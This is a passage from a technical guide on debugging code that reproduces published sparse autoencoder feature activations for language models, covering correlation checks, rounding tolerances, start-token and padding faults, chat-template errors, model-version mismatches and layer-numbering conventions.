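If every value is doubled, the correlation stays at 1 and only the slope and the relative error change. The cause would be a mistake in converting the vector to a feature value, such as a missing scaling step.

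In the third row, the local values are correct but appear one token late. Both lists sum to 19, and the squares of their values sum to 169. The products of the paired values sum to 12 × 4 + 3 × 12 = 84. Subtracting 19²/6, or about 60.2, from 84 and from 169 gives 23.8 and 108.8, so the correlation is 23.8/108.8, or about 0.22. A one-token shift can therefore look almost like complete failure. To detect this, the script can repeat the comparison after shifting the local values one or two positions in each direction. Here, shifting them one position earlier and dropping the unmatched token at the end restores a correlation of 1.

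The fourth row has only one wrong value, but its correlation is worse. The spurious 90 raises the local average to 18.2, so the tokens with real activations lie below it. Dropping the first token from both lists restores the correlation and slope to 1. The researcher should report the results with and without that token, since its value still needs an explanation. The largest relative error does not reveal the fault because the published value at that token is zero.

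The small extra values in the fifth row could come from an encoder without its threshold. The correlation is 0.9996, which rounds to 1.00, but the overlap drops to one half because all three extra values are on tokens that should be inactive.

If a passage has few active tokens, the correlation can be high even when activations are missing, because the peak dominates the calculation. If the local values were (0, 0, 0, 12, 0, 0), two of the three activations would be missing, yet the correlation would still be 0.93. GPT-2's stored passages have only about three active tokens each, so researchers should also look at the individual values.

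Pooling tokens from several passages provides more data but can hide errors within passages. Some passages activate a feature more than others, so local values can correlate with the published ones even if they are constant within each passage. Chen measured this effect on 400 neurons from an OpenAI dataset. Predicting every token's activation as the true average for its passage gave a mean correlation of 0.288. It is safer to compute the measures for each passage first and pool the tokens afterwards.

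### Rounding and tolerances

Two correct pipelines may still produce slightly different values because computers round numbers. Rounding a single number changes it by at most about 0.000006% in 32-bit arithmetic, 0.05% in float16 and 0.4% in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many language models use.

The error in a feature activation can be much larger, because the encoder adds many positive and negative terms that partly cancel. As a simplified example, suppose the encoder's weighted sum is 100.3 and its bias is −98, so the correct activation is 2.3. Near 100, bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 0.5, so 100.3 becomes 100.5 and the activation becomes 2.5, an error of nearly 9%. In float16, the sum becomes 100.3125 and the error is about 0.5%. In 32-bit arithmetic, the error is negligible. Strong activations usually suffer less because the same rounding error is a smaller share of the total.

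A threshold can turn a small rounding error into a larger difference. If the feature in this example had a threshold of 2.4, the correct activation would be 0, but the bfloat16 run would return 2.5. Correct code can therefore produce a few mismatched tokens near the threshold. The researcher can recognise them by looking at the encoder's output before the threshold is applied.

Published values may also be rounded. Apollo Research prints activations to three significant digits, so rounding alone could make a correct local result differ from a printed 1.58 × 10⁻² by up to about 0.3%.

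Chen reports correlations, which do not give a tolerance for individual activations. Researchers can measure that tolerance on their own setup by running the same tokens in 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic and recording the differences. If they have enough memory, they should start the comparison with published values in 32-bit, the format Neuronpedia lists for its Gemma Scope features. That listing may describe only the SAE, so the publisher could still have run the language model in 16-bit.

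A reasonable starting rule is to investigate differences of more than 1% when both runs use 32-bit numbers and more than 5% when either uses 16-bit. These limits come from the arithmetic above, not from measurements. They should apply only to tokens with at least a tenth of the passage's peak activation, since relative errors on very weak activations can be large but unimportant. They also assume that both runs use the same context. For crops, Chen's median correlation of 0.978 is a more realistic guide to what correct code achieves.

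### Mismatched features as a negative control

The encoder computes every feature at once, so the negative control needs no further model runs. In the last row of the table, the mismatched feature has a correlation of −0.43 and no overlap. On longer passages, an unrelated feature's correlation should usually be close to zero.

The mismatched feature has to fire somewhere in the passage. If all its values are zero, the correlation formula divides by zero and gives no result. This will happen often on 17-token crops because most features are inactive on most text. The script can pick mismatched features at random from those that do fire. It should use perhaps 20 of them, since any one might respond to the same words as the chosen feature.

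Both lists must come from the same text. GPT-2's crops nearly always place the peak on the ninth token, so the stored values of two unrelated features, each on its own passages, could appear to agree strongly just because both lists peak in the middle. Chen tested a rule that predicts 1 for the centre token and 0 for every other token, whatever the text. Over 500 features, its mean correlation with the stored activations was 0.732.

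If several mismatched features score highly even on the same text, the researcher should check whether the local values follow token position more than content. This is easier to see with passages whose activations peak in different places, such as Neuronpedia's longer Gemma examples.

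## Finding start-token and padding errors

Many language models are designed for sequences that begin with a start token. The tokenizers for Gemma and Llama 3 add one automatically, but the standard GPT-2 tokenizer doesn't, so the same capture function can be right for one model and wrong for another. Although the start token carries no content, leaving it out changes which token comes first, and the first position in a transformer behaves differently from the rest.

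### Why the first position is different

Each attention head divides a token's attention among that token and the ones before it, in shares that add up to 1 even when none of those tokens is relevant. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) explains that in that case the attention collects on a token with little content, usually the first, since every later token can attend to it. Researchers call this token an attention sink.

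The same token usually has massive activations, a few entries of the residual vector that are hundreds or thousands of times larger than typical ones. They make the vector's norm (its length, √Σxᵢ²) much larger than the norms at other positions.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced how these large entries arise in Llama and Qwen models in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output is a fixed linear function of its own vector, whatever the rest of the prompt contains. This function pushes the vector towards a direction that the MLP in one or two early blocks greatly amplifies. Later blocks add comparatively little, so the large entries stay in the residual stream until a block near the end cancels them. In Qwen3 8B, they appear in the seventh of 36 blocks and disappear in the last two.

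Which token comes first hardly matters. Sun and colleagues tested every token in the vocabularies of seven models at the first position and found that between 98.4% and 99.9% became outliers there, but rarely did at later positions. So if a script omits the start token, the first token of the text will almost always become the outlier.

The size of the outlier depends on the architecture. When Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with extra normalisation at the end of each attention and MLP layer, its largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520. Gemma 2 has normalisation in the same places, so a missing start token may be harder to notice in that model.

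### The start-token recomputation

Chen measured the effect on GPT-2 small, using Neuronpedia's stored crops and Joseph Bloom's layer-8 SAE. The table gives the median correlation per feature between the local and published values.

| Text | Start token | Further change | Median correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored crops | No | None | 0.082 |
| Stored crops | Yes | None | 0.978 |
| Longer passages made of joined crops, with full context | Yes | None | 0.999 |
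| Stored crops | No | First position removed | 0.985 |
| Stored crops | No | Each vector's own mean subtracted | 0.994 |

An earlier attempt without the start token gave 0.138 on a subsample of eight features and eight crops, so a small sample was enough to show that something was wrong.

Without the start token, the first word's vector had 29.4 times the median norm of the others. That word also accounted for a median of 84% of the SAE's total activation, compared with about 6% if 17 tokens shared it equally. The published activations at that position are usually zero, because most crops have their peak in the centre and only about three active tokens. The local run therefore produced a large spurious value there, like the first value in the previous section's example.

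### Two repairs and two possible causes

The last two rows of the table show repairs Chen tried without adding the start token. Removing the first position raised the correlation to 0.985, so the error was almost entirely at that position. The other tokens already had nearly the right pattern of activations, presumably because the first word served as their attention sink in place of the start token.

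The 0.985 is slightly higher than the 0.978 that Chen got by adding the start token, but only the 0.978 includes the first word of a crop. Cropping removes all the text before that word, so its value may differ from the published one even in a correct run.

Removing the first position also does not fix the research code. If a later analysis averages the vectors over a 17-token passage, and one vector is 29.4 times as long as each of the others, that vector contributes more to the average than the other 16 combined, even if they all point in the same direction.

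The other repair subtracts from each vector the average of its own 768 entries. This gave 0.994, even though the start token was still missing and the first position was still included. The first word's norm was as large as before relative to the others, so a large norm can't be the whole explanation, although Chen names the outlier as the cause.

A constructed example shows how subtracting a small number can make such a difference. Suppose the first token's vector has one entry of 3,000 and 767 zeros, while the other tokens' vectors have a norm of about 102. Subtracting the first vector's mean, about 3.9, from each of its entries shortens it by less than 0.1%, so the ratio of norms stays at about 29.4. But the part removed, a vector with 3.9 in all 768 places, has a norm of 108, which is about as large as the norm of an ordinary token's entire vector.

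That part can have a large effect on the features. If a vector has mean m, the mean adds

m × Σᵢ wᵢ

to the encoder's sum for a feature, where the wᵢ are the entries of the feature's encoder row. If an SAE trains only on vectors with a mean of zero, the sum of the wᵢ has little or no effect on its training, so it can end up at an arbitrary value. When the SAE later receives a vector with a large mean, many features may fire for no good reason.

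Chen's results fit this explanation. Since the error was at the first position, a median correlation of 0.082 implies that at least half the features had a badly wrong value there. Bloom's release post, *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, gives an average of only 65 active features per token at layer 8, out of about 25,000, so a vector like those in the training data should have affected few of the features Chen tested.

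Bloom probably trained this SAE on mean-centred vectors, but this is unconfirmed. The post's section on architecture and hyperparameters does not mention centring. It does mention a decoder bias, but the SAE subtracts that same learned vector from every input, whereas centring subtracts each vector's own mean. The evidence for centring is indirect. The post's code comes with a tutorial for TransformerLens, an interpretability library that centres GPT-2's residual vectors by default. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs centre each token's vector, but those SAEs are a separate release.

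The local run may therefore have had two faults, a missing start token and missing centring, and correcting either one hides most of the damage from the other. With a start token, the large-mean vector is at a position the script discards, so uncentred code still reaches 0.978. Centring stops the outlier from disturbing most features, so code without a start token reaches 0.994. A researcher who stopped after the first repair that restored agreement could leave the other fault in place, because other changes might have restored it too.

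Two further tests would help separate the causes. The first is running the crops with both the start token and centring to see whether agreement rises above 0.978. The second is counting the active features on the start token's vector with and without centring. If the SAE was trained on centred vectors, the count should be in the thousands without centring and much closer to the usual 65 with it.

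### Positions excluded from SAE training

Some published SAEs were trained without activations from the first position. *Gemma Scope* excluded start, end and padding tokens from both SAE training and evaluation. The published record may therefore have no activation for the start token. If it does have one, the encoder that produced it was never trained on such vectors, so the activation is weak evidence about the text.

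The local run should still include the start token in the model's input. Gemma Scope excluded the start token's vector from the SAE's training data, but the token was in the input when the model computed the vectors for the other tokens. The script in the previous section likewise keeps the start token in the input and drops its value.

*Qwen-Scope* filtered vectors by norm instead of by token, but does not give the cutoff. Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm, and each removed about 0.8% of the vectors in the early and middle layers they tested. This suggests a wide gap between the outliers and the other vectors, so a researcher can exclude any position whose vector exceeds ten times the median norm without knowing Qwen-Scope's exact rule. Qwen's tokenizers don't add a start token by default, so an excluded position may well contain a real word.

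Even if an SAE was trained on the outliers, its activations on them mostly reflect the outliers themselves. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on GPT-2 that keep 64 features active per token. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 were at least partly aligned with the direction in which the outliers vary most.

Excluding the first position does not always remove the outliers. Delisle and Tan found that a single direction accounts for 97% of the variance in the residual vectors in the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, but only 3% when they exclude the first position. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a single direction still accounts for 99.7% after the same exclusion. Sun and colleagues found that full stops and line breaks can also become outliers, because they attend mostly to themselves in early layers. McClendon and colleagues therefore locate the sink by finding the largest activations instead of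 assuming that it is the first token.

### Double start tokens, padding and packing

We can predict the signs of several related faults from the same mechanism. The predictions below are based on how transformers compute attention, not on measurements.

A sequence can have two start tokens if the tokenizer adds one and the script adds another, or if the text already contains one, for example from a chat template. If the script drops only the first value, the second start token's value remains and every later value is one position late.

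If a prompt begins with two start tokens, their residual vectors should be identical in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. The second token can attend only to itself and the first, which is identical, so its attention output is the same however it divides its attention between them. Position affects only how these models divide attention, so the two vectors remain equal through every block, apart from rounding. GPT-2 adds a different learned vector at each position, so the two residual vectors will differ.

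Padding errors arise when a program runs several passages at once and fills the shorter ones with padding tokens to make them all the same length. Padding on the right cannot change the vectors of the real tokens, because those tokens never attend to later positions. The script only has to discard the padding tokens' vectors. Delisle and Tan pad on the right and exclude the padding from their SAE training data.

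With left padding, the model needs an attention mask that hides the padding from the real tokens, and position numbers that start at the first real token. Without the mask, the real tokens attend to the padding, and the first padding token may become the sink. If only the position numbers are wrong, GPT-2 adds the wrong position vector to every token. Llama, Gemma and Qwen use only the distances between tokens, so shifting every position by the same amount makes no difference beyond rounding.

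Left padding can also make the script read the wrong rows. Suppose it runs a 17-token passage in a batch with a 20-token one, with a start token added before each. The shorter sequence gets three padding tokens, so its start token is in row 4. If the script drops row 1 and keeps the next 17, it returns two padding tokens, the start token and the first 14 tokens of the passage. The passage's values are then three positions late, which a test for shifts of one or two positions would miss.

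GPT-2 has no padding token, so researchers often pad with its end-of-text token, which is also its start token. If a script builds the attention mask by hiding every copy of this token, it also hides the real start token. The token IDs look correct, but the first word can attend only to itself and will probably become the outlier.

Packing avoids padding by joining several documents into one long sequence. If the capture code packs published passages, tokens in later passages can attend to earlier ones unless a mask separates them. The first passage should then match the published values while later ones may not, and changing the order should change which passages fail to match. The published text may also come from packed documents, so a stored passage can have an end-of-text token in the middle, which the local run should keep.

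To compute activations for new text, Chen's code cut each document into chunks of 127 tokens and ran each chunk separately with its own start token, rather than packing. This gave sequences of 128 tokens, the length used to train the SAE.

### Locating the fault

Three checks distinguish most of these errors. The first is to print the token IDs, attention mask and position numbers the model received. Printing the text is not enough because many tools hide special tokens when they convert IDs back to text.

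The next check is to plot the norm of the residual vector at each position, divided by the median norm for the passage. A middle layer is best because very large norms are usually absent from the first few blocks and the last. Many models normally have a large value at the start token. If the publisher used a start token, a large value at the first word suggests that the token is missing or masked.

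The third check recomputes the agreement after removing the first position from both lists. If the agreement improves greatly, the error is at that position, but Chen's repairs show that this result does not identify the cause.

| Fault | Token IDs and mask | Norm by position | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing start token | IDs begin with the first word | First word is an outlier | Recovers without the first position |
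| Two start tokens | Same special ID twice | Often two outliers, equal in Llama, Gemma and Qwen | Values one position late if the script drops only one |
| Left padding without a mask | Padding IDs first, mask absent | First padding token may be an outlier | Longest passage in the batch is correct, shorter ones are not |
| Start token masked as padding | IDs correct, mask hides the start token | First word is probably an outlier | Probably recovers without the first position |
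| Packed passages without separation | Several passages in one sequence | Main outlier at the start of the sequence | First passage is correct, later ones may not be |

If running a failing passage alone makes its values match the published ones, the fault is in how the code combines passages.

It may be unclear whether the publisher used a start token. Neuronpedia's *6-RES-JB*, the page for the layer-6 SAE in Bloom's release, shows a context size of 128 but no start-token setting in its default view. The option to hide the start token in search results suggests that Neuronpedia's own runs include one. If the page gives no clue, the researcher can run the passages with and without a start token and compare the results.

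After adding a missing start token, the researcher should repeat both the norm plot and the comparison. The first word's norm should fall to about that of the other words, and its activation should move towards the published value. Subtracting the mean would not lower the norm in this way, so the plot can confirm that the start token was missing even when either repair would restore the correlation.

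## Finding chat-template errors

A chat-tuned model needs extra tokens besides the start token. Developers train it on conversations in a fixed format, and a chat template converts a list of messages into that format. If the capture code gets the format wrong, the model still runs and the SAE still returns activations. Comparing them with published activations usually won't reveal the error, because most published activations come from plain text.

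### What a template adds

Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to the Transformers library, explains that a chat model continues a sequence of tokens, as a base model does. The structure of the chat exists only as extra tokens in that sequence. Role markers open each message and identify its sender as the user, the assistant (the model) or the system, whose message holds general instructions. Another marker usually ends the message. Some templates insert default system text when a conversation has none, and a few, such as Llama 3.2's, add the current date. Reasoning models also have markers around the text they write before answering. The template can also open the assistant's turn, so that the model's next token begins a reply.

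Models with the same base can use different chat formats. Hugging Face's example is Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, which both derive from Mistral 7B but mark the user's messages differently. The capture code should therefore load the template supplied with the exact model it runs.

Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities* uses the message "What is 2 * 3?" in an example for Qwen3-0.6B, a small chat-tuned model from Alibaba. The message has eight tokens as plain text and 16 with the template and an assistant opening. In the table, ␣ stands for a space.

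| Position | Tokens | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Marker that opens a turn, "user", line break | Template |
| 4–11 | "What", "␣is", "␣", "2", "␣*", "␣", "3", "?" | Message |
| 12–13 | Marker that ends a turn, line break | Template |
| 14–16 | Marker that opens a turn, "assistant", line break | Template, if the code requests an assistant opening |

The message keeps its eight tokens in this example, but a template can also change the message. Gemma's template strips spaces and line breaks from both ends of a message. Stored passages often begin with a space, so a first token of " the" would become "the", which has a different ID. Qwen3's template keeps the space but puts a line break before the message. If the message also starts with a line break, the tokenizer merges the two into one token.

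Reasoning markers mainly affect the end of the prompt. If the caller turns reasoning off, Qwen3's template adds an empty reasoning block after the assistant opening, which makes the prompt four tokens longer. Researchers sometimes supply the first words of the model's reply. According to Hugging Face, supplying them as ordinary content closes the reasoning block first, while supplying them as reasoning leaves it open. The same words can therefore follow different tokens.

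### Common faults

Without a chat template, the model processes the message as the start of a document. Qwen's tokenizer adds no start token, so the large outlier activation that usually appears at the first position falls on the first word of the message. In a correctly formatted prompt, the turn-opening marker comes first, so the outlier should appear there instead.

Code can also apply the template twice, for example when one function formats the text and another treats the formatted text as a new user message. In the Qwen3 example, this would lengthen the prompt from 16 tokens to 24 and move the first word from position 4 to position 7. The prompt is still a valid sequence of tokens, so no error appears.

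If the chat template already includes a start token, the tokenizer can add a second one. Hugging Face recommends tokenising with `apply_chat_template`. Code that tokenises the formatted text later should set `add_special_tokens=False`. In the Hugging Face post *duplicated bos_token when using apply_chat_template with Tokenizer*, irvingjr shows code that sets this option to true, which produces two start tokens. irvingjr adds that SFTTrainer, a common fine-tuning tool, uses the same setting. The fault can occur with Llama and Gemma, but not with Qwen's default settings.

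The `add_generation_prompt` option controls whether the template adds the assistant opening. Hugging Face's text-generation pipeline turns it on by default, but Hugging Face recommends turning it off when preparing training data, so capture code adapted from a training script may lack the opening. If the last message comes from the assistant, the pipeline continues that message instead of opening a new one. The option has no effect for Llama 2 but does add an assistant opening for Llama 3, although Hugging Face's guide names Llama as a model for which it has no effect.

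A missing or extra assistant opening cannot change the vectors of the message, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. A comparison limited to the message will therefore miss the error. The error matters if the research uses the vector at the end of the prompt, where many researchers look for the model's evaluation of the preceding text.

System text comes before the message, so changing it can change the activations at every message token. An example template in AWS's *Handling Custom Chat Templates and Tokenizers* inserts "You are a helpful assistant." whenever the first message is not a system message. In Qwen's format, this would add 11 tokens. Two researchers who send only the user's message may therefore give the model different prompts if their copies of the template differ. If a template inserts today's date, the same code can produce different activations on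 different days, so the researcher should use the same date in every run.

The code can also read the wrong token even when the token IDs are correct. In the Qwen3 example, "the last token" could mean the question mark at position 11, the end marker at 12, or the line break at 13 or 16. *Qwen-Scope* compares benchmarks by the features active at the last token of each question, so choosing a different token would change which features it counts.

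The end of the prompt can vary within one study too. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) trained classifiers on ChatGPT-4o's activations to detect content such as violence. They put each plain-text passage into a user message after a default system message, and in another version they also asked whether the passage contained violence. Their example with the question ends with the opening of an assistant message, but their example without it does not. The last-token vectors in these two examples therefore come from different parts of the chat format.

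| Fault | Token IDs | Activations on the message |
|---|---|---|
| No template | Role markers missing | May change, especially at the first word |
| Template applied twice | Two user openings | May change, and appear at later positions |
| Second start token | Same special ID twice at the beginning | One position late, and may change slightly |
| Missing or extra assistant opening | Differ only after the message | Unchanged |
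| Different system text or date | Differ before the message | May change |
| Wrong token read as the last | Correct | Unchanged, but the code returns the wrong vector |

These effects follow from how the models process tokens, but the researcher would have to measure how much a given change in system text alters a particular feature.

### Which references can test a template

Neuronpedia's dashboards for base models use plain text. One page for a layer-15 Gemma Scope feature lists passages from the Pile, and another for a layer-14 Llama Scope feature lists SlimPajama, also a public text collection. Matching the values on these dashboards shows that the capture code works without a chat template. The match doesn't validate the template, because the code that applies it never runs.

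A suitable reference would be a stored passage that includes role markers and has an activation for each token. Neuronpedia hosts SAEs for several chat-tuned models, including Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 7B, but its list of releases does not show whether the SAEs' examples are in chat format. To find out, the researcher can download the records for a few features and search the tokens for role markers.

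Some examples may show no template markers even though the publisher ran them with a template. For the chat-tuned Gemma 2 9B SAEs, *Gemma Scope* used ordinary documents with the opening of a user turn added before the text and the opening of an assistant turn added after it. Neuronpedia might have done the same for its dashboards but stored only the document. If a plain passage fails for one of these SAEs, it is worth rerunning it with both openings added.

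The other option is a live service that accepts chat messages and returns both tokens and feature activations, but Neuronpedia does not appear to offer one. In version 1.9.0 of its inference API, Neuronpedia describes the activation functions as taking text prompts and mentions chat messages only in the steering functions. Neuronpedia's guide *Steering* describes a public chat function that returns the model's replies with and without steering, but does not mention feature activations.

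Researchers can get around this by applying the template themselves and sending the formatted text to the ordinary activation function. They should first check the tokens the server returns. Each role marker should be a single special token, not several pieces of ordinary text. If the server adds its own start token, they should leave that token out of the text they submit.

This method provides outside activations for the role markers and for the message in its chat context. It doesn't show that the template is right, because the researcher's code generated the text that both pipelines processed. If that code inserted the wrong system text, the activations would still match.

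The chat function can partly test the template. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely token, so the unsteered reply should begin the same way as the local model's. A different beginning suggests that the two prompts differ, although rounding can also change a reply when two tokens are almost equally likely. An identical beginning is only weak evidence that the prompts match, since a model may answer "6" to "What is 2 * 3?" with or without the right markers.

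### Testing the template in stages

A researcher can separate template errors from other faults by adding one part at a time:

1. Run a published plain-text passage without the template, on the exact model the publisher used. If this fails, fix it before testing the template.
2. Format a short message with the research code and print its token IDs. Compare them with the IDs from the template supplied by the model's developer, using the same system text, date and reasoning setting.
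3. Compare the IDs with those of the publisher's chat-formatted passage, or with the tokens the live server returns. Stop at the first difference and find its cause.
4. Once the IDs match, compare the activations on the message tokens.
5. Compare the role markers separately, including the token that the research treats as the last.

The second step should use a new script that calls `apply_chat_template` with tokenising turned on. If the script calls the research code's own formatting function instead, any mistake in that function will appear in both lists. If the research uses conversations with two or more user messages, the test should include one. Qwen3's template may include an empty reasoning block in the latest reply but leave it out once another message follows, so adding a message can change the tokens before it.

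If the token IDs match but the activations differ, the first position where they differ helps locate the cause. For example, if the activations match through the end of the system message and differ from there on, the attention mask may be stopping later tokens from attending to the system message, or the position numbers may restart after it. An error that affects only the assistant opening cannot be the cause, because the assistant opening comes after the first difference.

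Role markers need a separate comparison because an SAE's activations on them may be unreliable. *Gemma Scope* excluded the tokens that open a user turn from the training data for its chat-tuned SAEs, but kept those that open an assistant turn. The excluded tokens have much larger activation norms and are the same in every document. A feature's value on them is therefore a poor reference, even if the local and published values match. Large values on these tokens can also dominate the correlation for the whole prompt.

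The markers may still matter to the research, since Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) report in *Breaking the Block* that changing activations on special tokens through an SAE can improve a model's replies. They also argue that the usual training method, which cuts joined texts into blocks of fixed length, is harmful for chat-tuned models because tokens attend to unrelated conversations. They process the data in sequence instead. A single well-formed conversation may therefore differ from the contexts used to train an SAE on joined blocks, though this need not affect whether two correct pipelines agree.

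### SAEs trained on a different version of the model

A comparison on chat input may fail because of the model version rather than the template. If the publisher used the base model and the researcher uses its chat-tuned version, the activations will differ even on plain text. Comparing token IDs usually won't reveal this mismatch, because the two versions normally share a tokenizer, but the first step above will. If the values match after the researcher loads the base model, the model version was the problem.

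Researchers often deliberately apply an SAE trained on one version of a model, base or chat-tuned, to the other, because training a new SAE is expensive. *Gemma Scope* builds on experiments from 2024 that tested this with SAEs from a middle layer of three models. The table compares each SAE's results on its own base model and on the chat-tuned version. Both runs used web text without a chat template and excluded vectors with extreme norms. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the vectors that the SAE's reconstruction captures.

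| Model | Active features per token: base → chat-tuned | Explained variance: base → chat-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 95 → 126 | 68.1% → 60.9% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 22 → 18 | 74.4% → 59.2% |
| Gemma 1 2B | 39 → 219 | 77.6% → −1,499% |

The first two SAEs transferred fairly well. The reconstruction for Gemma 1 was much worse than using the average vector every time, probably because the model's base and chat-tuned weights differ unusually widely. In Mistral, extreme vectors made up less than 1% of the tokens, but including them reduced the explained variance on the chat-tuned model to 32.2%. Fine-tuning the SAE on 5 million tokens from that model raised the explained variance to 65.4%, close to the 69.4% of an SAE trained on the chat-tuned model from the start.

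*Gemma Scope* made a similar comparison on replies that the chat-tuned Gemma 2 9B wrote to 1,024 prompts. The model's next-token predictions were only slightly worse when its vectors were replaced with the base SAE's reconstructions than with the chat-tuned SAE's. The gap in reconstruction error was larger. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning mostly changes the strength of existing features and adds some chat-specific ones that have little effect on the next token.

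An SAE can transfer well, in the sense of reconstructing both models well, even if a particular feature's activation is 8 in one and 12 in the other. If Lieberum and colleagues are right, comparing activations between the two models should often show a high correlation but different slopes for different features, whereas a missing scaling step should give roughly the same slope for every feature. This distinction is a prediction from their hypothesis and needs testing on several features before anyone relies on it.

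Rescaling the vectors does not fix the problem. *Gemma Scope* reports that scaling the activations of the chat-tuned Gemma 2 9B to the base model's average norm reduced the number of active features but very slightly worsened the balance between sparsity and reconstruction error.

Transfer can also depend on the layer. *DLM-Scope* (2026) compared base and chat-tuned SAEs inside the chat-tuned version of Dream-7B, which generates text by gradually filling in masked tokens. The two SAEs behaved similarly in layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23, but their effects on the model's loss diverged in layer 27, the deepest one tested. The other models here don't generate text this way, so the same pattern may not hold for them.

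The normal level of reconstruction error varies too much between SAEs for the error alone to identify a wrong model version. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied official Gemma Scope SAEs to models after setting some of their weights to zero. The Gemma 2 2B SAE left 26.7% of the variance unexplained on the intact model. The Gemma 3 1B SAE left 1.1% unexplained on the intact model and only 2.4% after one pruning method had removed half the weights. A low error therefore doesn't prove that the weights are right. It is more useful to compare the suspect model's error with the error of the same SAE on the publisher's model, using the same text.

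Qwen3.5-27B is the only model in *Qwen-Scope* whose SAEs come from the chat-tuned version, but these SAEs were also trained on pretraining text, which may have included few role markers. The chat-tuned Qwen3-8B has no SAEs of its own in the release. A researcher studying it can first test the capture function on the base model against the published values, then change only the model and add the template. The published values validate only the first run, so any later changes need their own tests.

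Two OpenAI papers took different approaches to using SAEs on chat models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) applied an SAE trained on the GPT-4o base model directly to conversations with its chat-tuned versions. Tillman and Mossing trained their SAE on 136 billion tokens from the base model, then on another 7.7 billion from ChatGPT-4o in chat format. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) used mixed data from the start, with five-eighths pretraining text, a quarter written reasoning and an eighth instruction-following examples. Checking code against published activations from any of these SAEs requires the final SAE weights and the model that produced the activations.

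The same applies to a model that researchers fine-tune themselves. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* fine-tunes the chat-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and measures how its feature activations drift. In a study like this, the comparison with published values should come before training, because a difference found afterwards could be the drift the researchers want to measure.

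## Finding layer-indexing errors

Even with the right tokens and model version, the code can take its vectors from the wrong layer. "Layer 12" can mean several different vectors, and choosing the wrong one raises no error.

### What a layer number can mean

Projects differ in whether they count blocks from zero or one, and in whether a layer number refers to the vector entering the block or the one leaving it. A vector's position in a captured list also depends on whether the list includes the embedding. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes the list `hidden_states` as the output of each layer plus an optional initial embedding output, so GPT-2 small has 13 entries for its 12 blocks.

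If the list starts with the embedding as entry 0, and blocks count from zero, then:

input to block L = entry L

output of block L = entry L + 1

The output of block 7 and the input to block 8 are therefore the same vector, entry 8. "Layer 12" can refer to three different entries:

| Meaning of "layer 12" | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input to the twelfth block, counting from one | 11 |
| Output of the twelfth block, counting from one | 12 |
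| Input to block 12, counting from zero | 12 |
| Output of block 12, counting from zero | 13 |

If the list leaves out the embedding, each vector's index is one lower.

Conventions can differ even within a paper. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) uses h^(ℓ) for the vector that layer ℓ receives and h^(ℓ+1) for the vector it produces. Its experiments on "layer 3" of Pythia-70M, however, use the output of `gpt_neox.layers[3]`, which would be h^(4) in that notation. The appendix confirms the site by giving its TransformerLens name, `blocks.3.hook_resid_post`. In TransformerLens, `resid_pre` is the residual stream entering a block and `resid_post` is the stream leaving it. The values captured at `gpt_neox.layers[3]` and `blocks.3.hook_resid_post` may still differ if TransformerLens centres the vectors, as it does by default for GPT-2.

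A layer described in words can be harder to identify. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, take activations from "layer 30 (last layer before the output)" of Llama 3 8B. That model has 32 blocks, so its last block is number 31 or 32, depending on whether the count starts at zero or one. The paper also numbers the embedding layer as 0. If it uses the same count throughout, layer 30 is hidden-state entry 30, but the output of block 30, counting blocks from zero, is entry 31.

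The number of layers in a results table can show whether the embedding was counted as a layer. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (Marín, 2026) reports attention results for 41 layers of LLaMA-2 13B, which has 40 blocks. The extra layer is presumably the embedding, although Hugging Face documents attention weights only for the blocks.

Researchers can identify the embedding in their list of captured activations without an SAE. In Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, entry 0 depends only on the token, so two occurrences of the same token have identical vectors there. In later entries, the preceding text normally makes them differ. GPT-2 adds a position vector to the token embedding, so the test must compare the same token at the same position in two passages with different preceding text.

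### Two published conventions

In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) use the GPT-2 small SAE for layer 8 to look for features that fire when GPT-2 completes a sentence with the wrong name. They capture the SAE's input at `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre`, the residual stream entering block 8, so the correct vector is entry 8. Code that records the output of block 8 gets entry 9.

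*Gemma Scope* also numbers layers from zero, starting with the first block after the embedding, but its residual SAEs read the stream after the block's MLP. The SAE for layer 12 therefore needs the output of block 12, which is `hidden_states[13]`. A researcher who correctly used `hidden_states[8]` for GPT-2 might use `hidden_states[12]` for Gemma and get the output of block 11.

| SAE | Site | Entry in a list with the embedding | Block whose output to record |
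|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 8 | Input to block 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Gemma Scope, layer 12 | Output of block 12 | 13 | 12 |

*Qwen-Scope* numbers the layers 1–28 for Qwen3-1.7B and 1–64 for Qwen3.5-27B in its overview of the release, but the files may be numbered differently. If the Qwen3-1.7B folder contains a layer 0 but no layer 28, the files are numbered from zero.

The file names do not show whether the SAE takes the block's input or output. If it takes the output, a file for layer 12 needs entry 12 of `hidden_states` when layers are numbered from one, and entry 13 when they are numbered from zero. The release's usage code should show which activations to use, because it must either select an entry from `hidden_states` or record a particular block. If the code is unclear, the researcher can compare the published activations with local values from every entry, as described below.

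### The last entry may already be normalised

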